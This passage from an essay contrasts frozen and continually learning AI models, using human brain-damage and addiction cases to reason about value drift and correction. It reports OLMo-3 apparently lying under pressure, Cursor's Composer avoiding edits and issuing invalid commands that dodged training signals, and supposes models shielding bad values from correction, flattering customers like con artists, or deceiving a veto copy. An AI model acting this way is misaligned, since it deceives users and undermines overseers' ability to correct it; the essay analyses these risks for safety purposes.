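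A frozen model lacks both the slow learning and the current reward that Molaison kept. His case therefore supports only the idea that values acquired earlier can still guide people who can add little to what they know. The closest human evidence on losing current reward signals comes from the Parkinson's patients who became apathetic after surgery and cuts to their dopamine drugs, while their cognitive scores stayed the same. This does not imply that a model would be apathetic too, because it produces text whenever someone runs it and needs nothing to energise it.

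### Stability and correction

Frozen weights have a safety advantage because the model people use is the one its developers tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. After six months, it is no longer the model that passed the evaluation. Notes can also change a frozen model's behavior, for example by recording that a forbidden shortcut worked, but people can read notes much more easily than weights.

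The same stability preserves mistakes. If training leaves a model willing to lie under pressure, as it apparently did with OLMo-3, the model will be just as willing after a million conversations. A person who lies to a friend may see that the friend is hurt and be more honest afterwards, whereas the model may apologise and then lie again in the next conversation.

Reward corrects people in this way throughout their lives, and it keeps their motives tied to the reactions that produced them. A man whose innate circuits stopped responding to prinsesstårta would lose interest after a few slices. But this continued learning also allows a drug to sensitise the dopamine system, or applause to turn a doctor who wanted to heal people into one who wants to be famous. Byrnes imagines a newly sworn-in president who wants to stay honest. He can give an honest accountant his bank passwords and meet regularly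 with a plain-spoken friend, but he has no reliable way to decide what he will want in six months. Byrnes expects the same difficulty with any AI that keeps learning.

Small changes can add up quickly if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a model has an unwanted habit that appears in one conversation in 1,000, and each update raises the odds by 1 per cent, too little for a test to detect. With an update every five hours, the habit would appear in about 4 conversations in 1,000 after a month and in about 86 in 100 after six months. Developers would probably notice long before then, just as Cursor's engineers noticed when Composer began to avoid editing. They would find it harder to notice a gradual change in something they do not measure, such as how the model treats people outside the conversation.

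### If models learned from reward throughout their use

A language model that learned continually from reward would be more like a brain, and human evidence about how motives change over years would be more relevant to it. Addiction and the Parkinson's drugs might then be better comparisons than EVR, whose brain damage happened once. The model would still differ from a brain because its reward would come from outside software and would only train later behaviour.

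Much would depend on what the software rewarded. Human innate circuits respond to pain, company and food as well as approval. A commercial model would probably learn mostly from whether customers accepted its work. Byrnes already worries that reinforcement learning weakens the decency a model gets from imitating people, and learning from customer acceptance could weaken it further with every update. The model might come to resemble the con artist, who knows what his victims value and pleases them for his own gain.

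However, people can protect their values from rewards they expect, as the woman does when she takes the longer route home to avoid the bar. Turner and Pope's shard theory suggests that a model that had come to care about honesty might similarly avoid situations that would train it to lie. Composer's invalid commands show that a model's behaviour can affect its training in this way, since each one removed an example that would have counted against the model. But that behaviour protected a fault, and a model with bad values could shield them from correction just as well.

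Byrnes has considered keeping an earlier copy of the model and letting it veto some of the later version's decisions. He thinks this may be a good idea, but the later version might learn to deceive the copy. The later version might also have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back.
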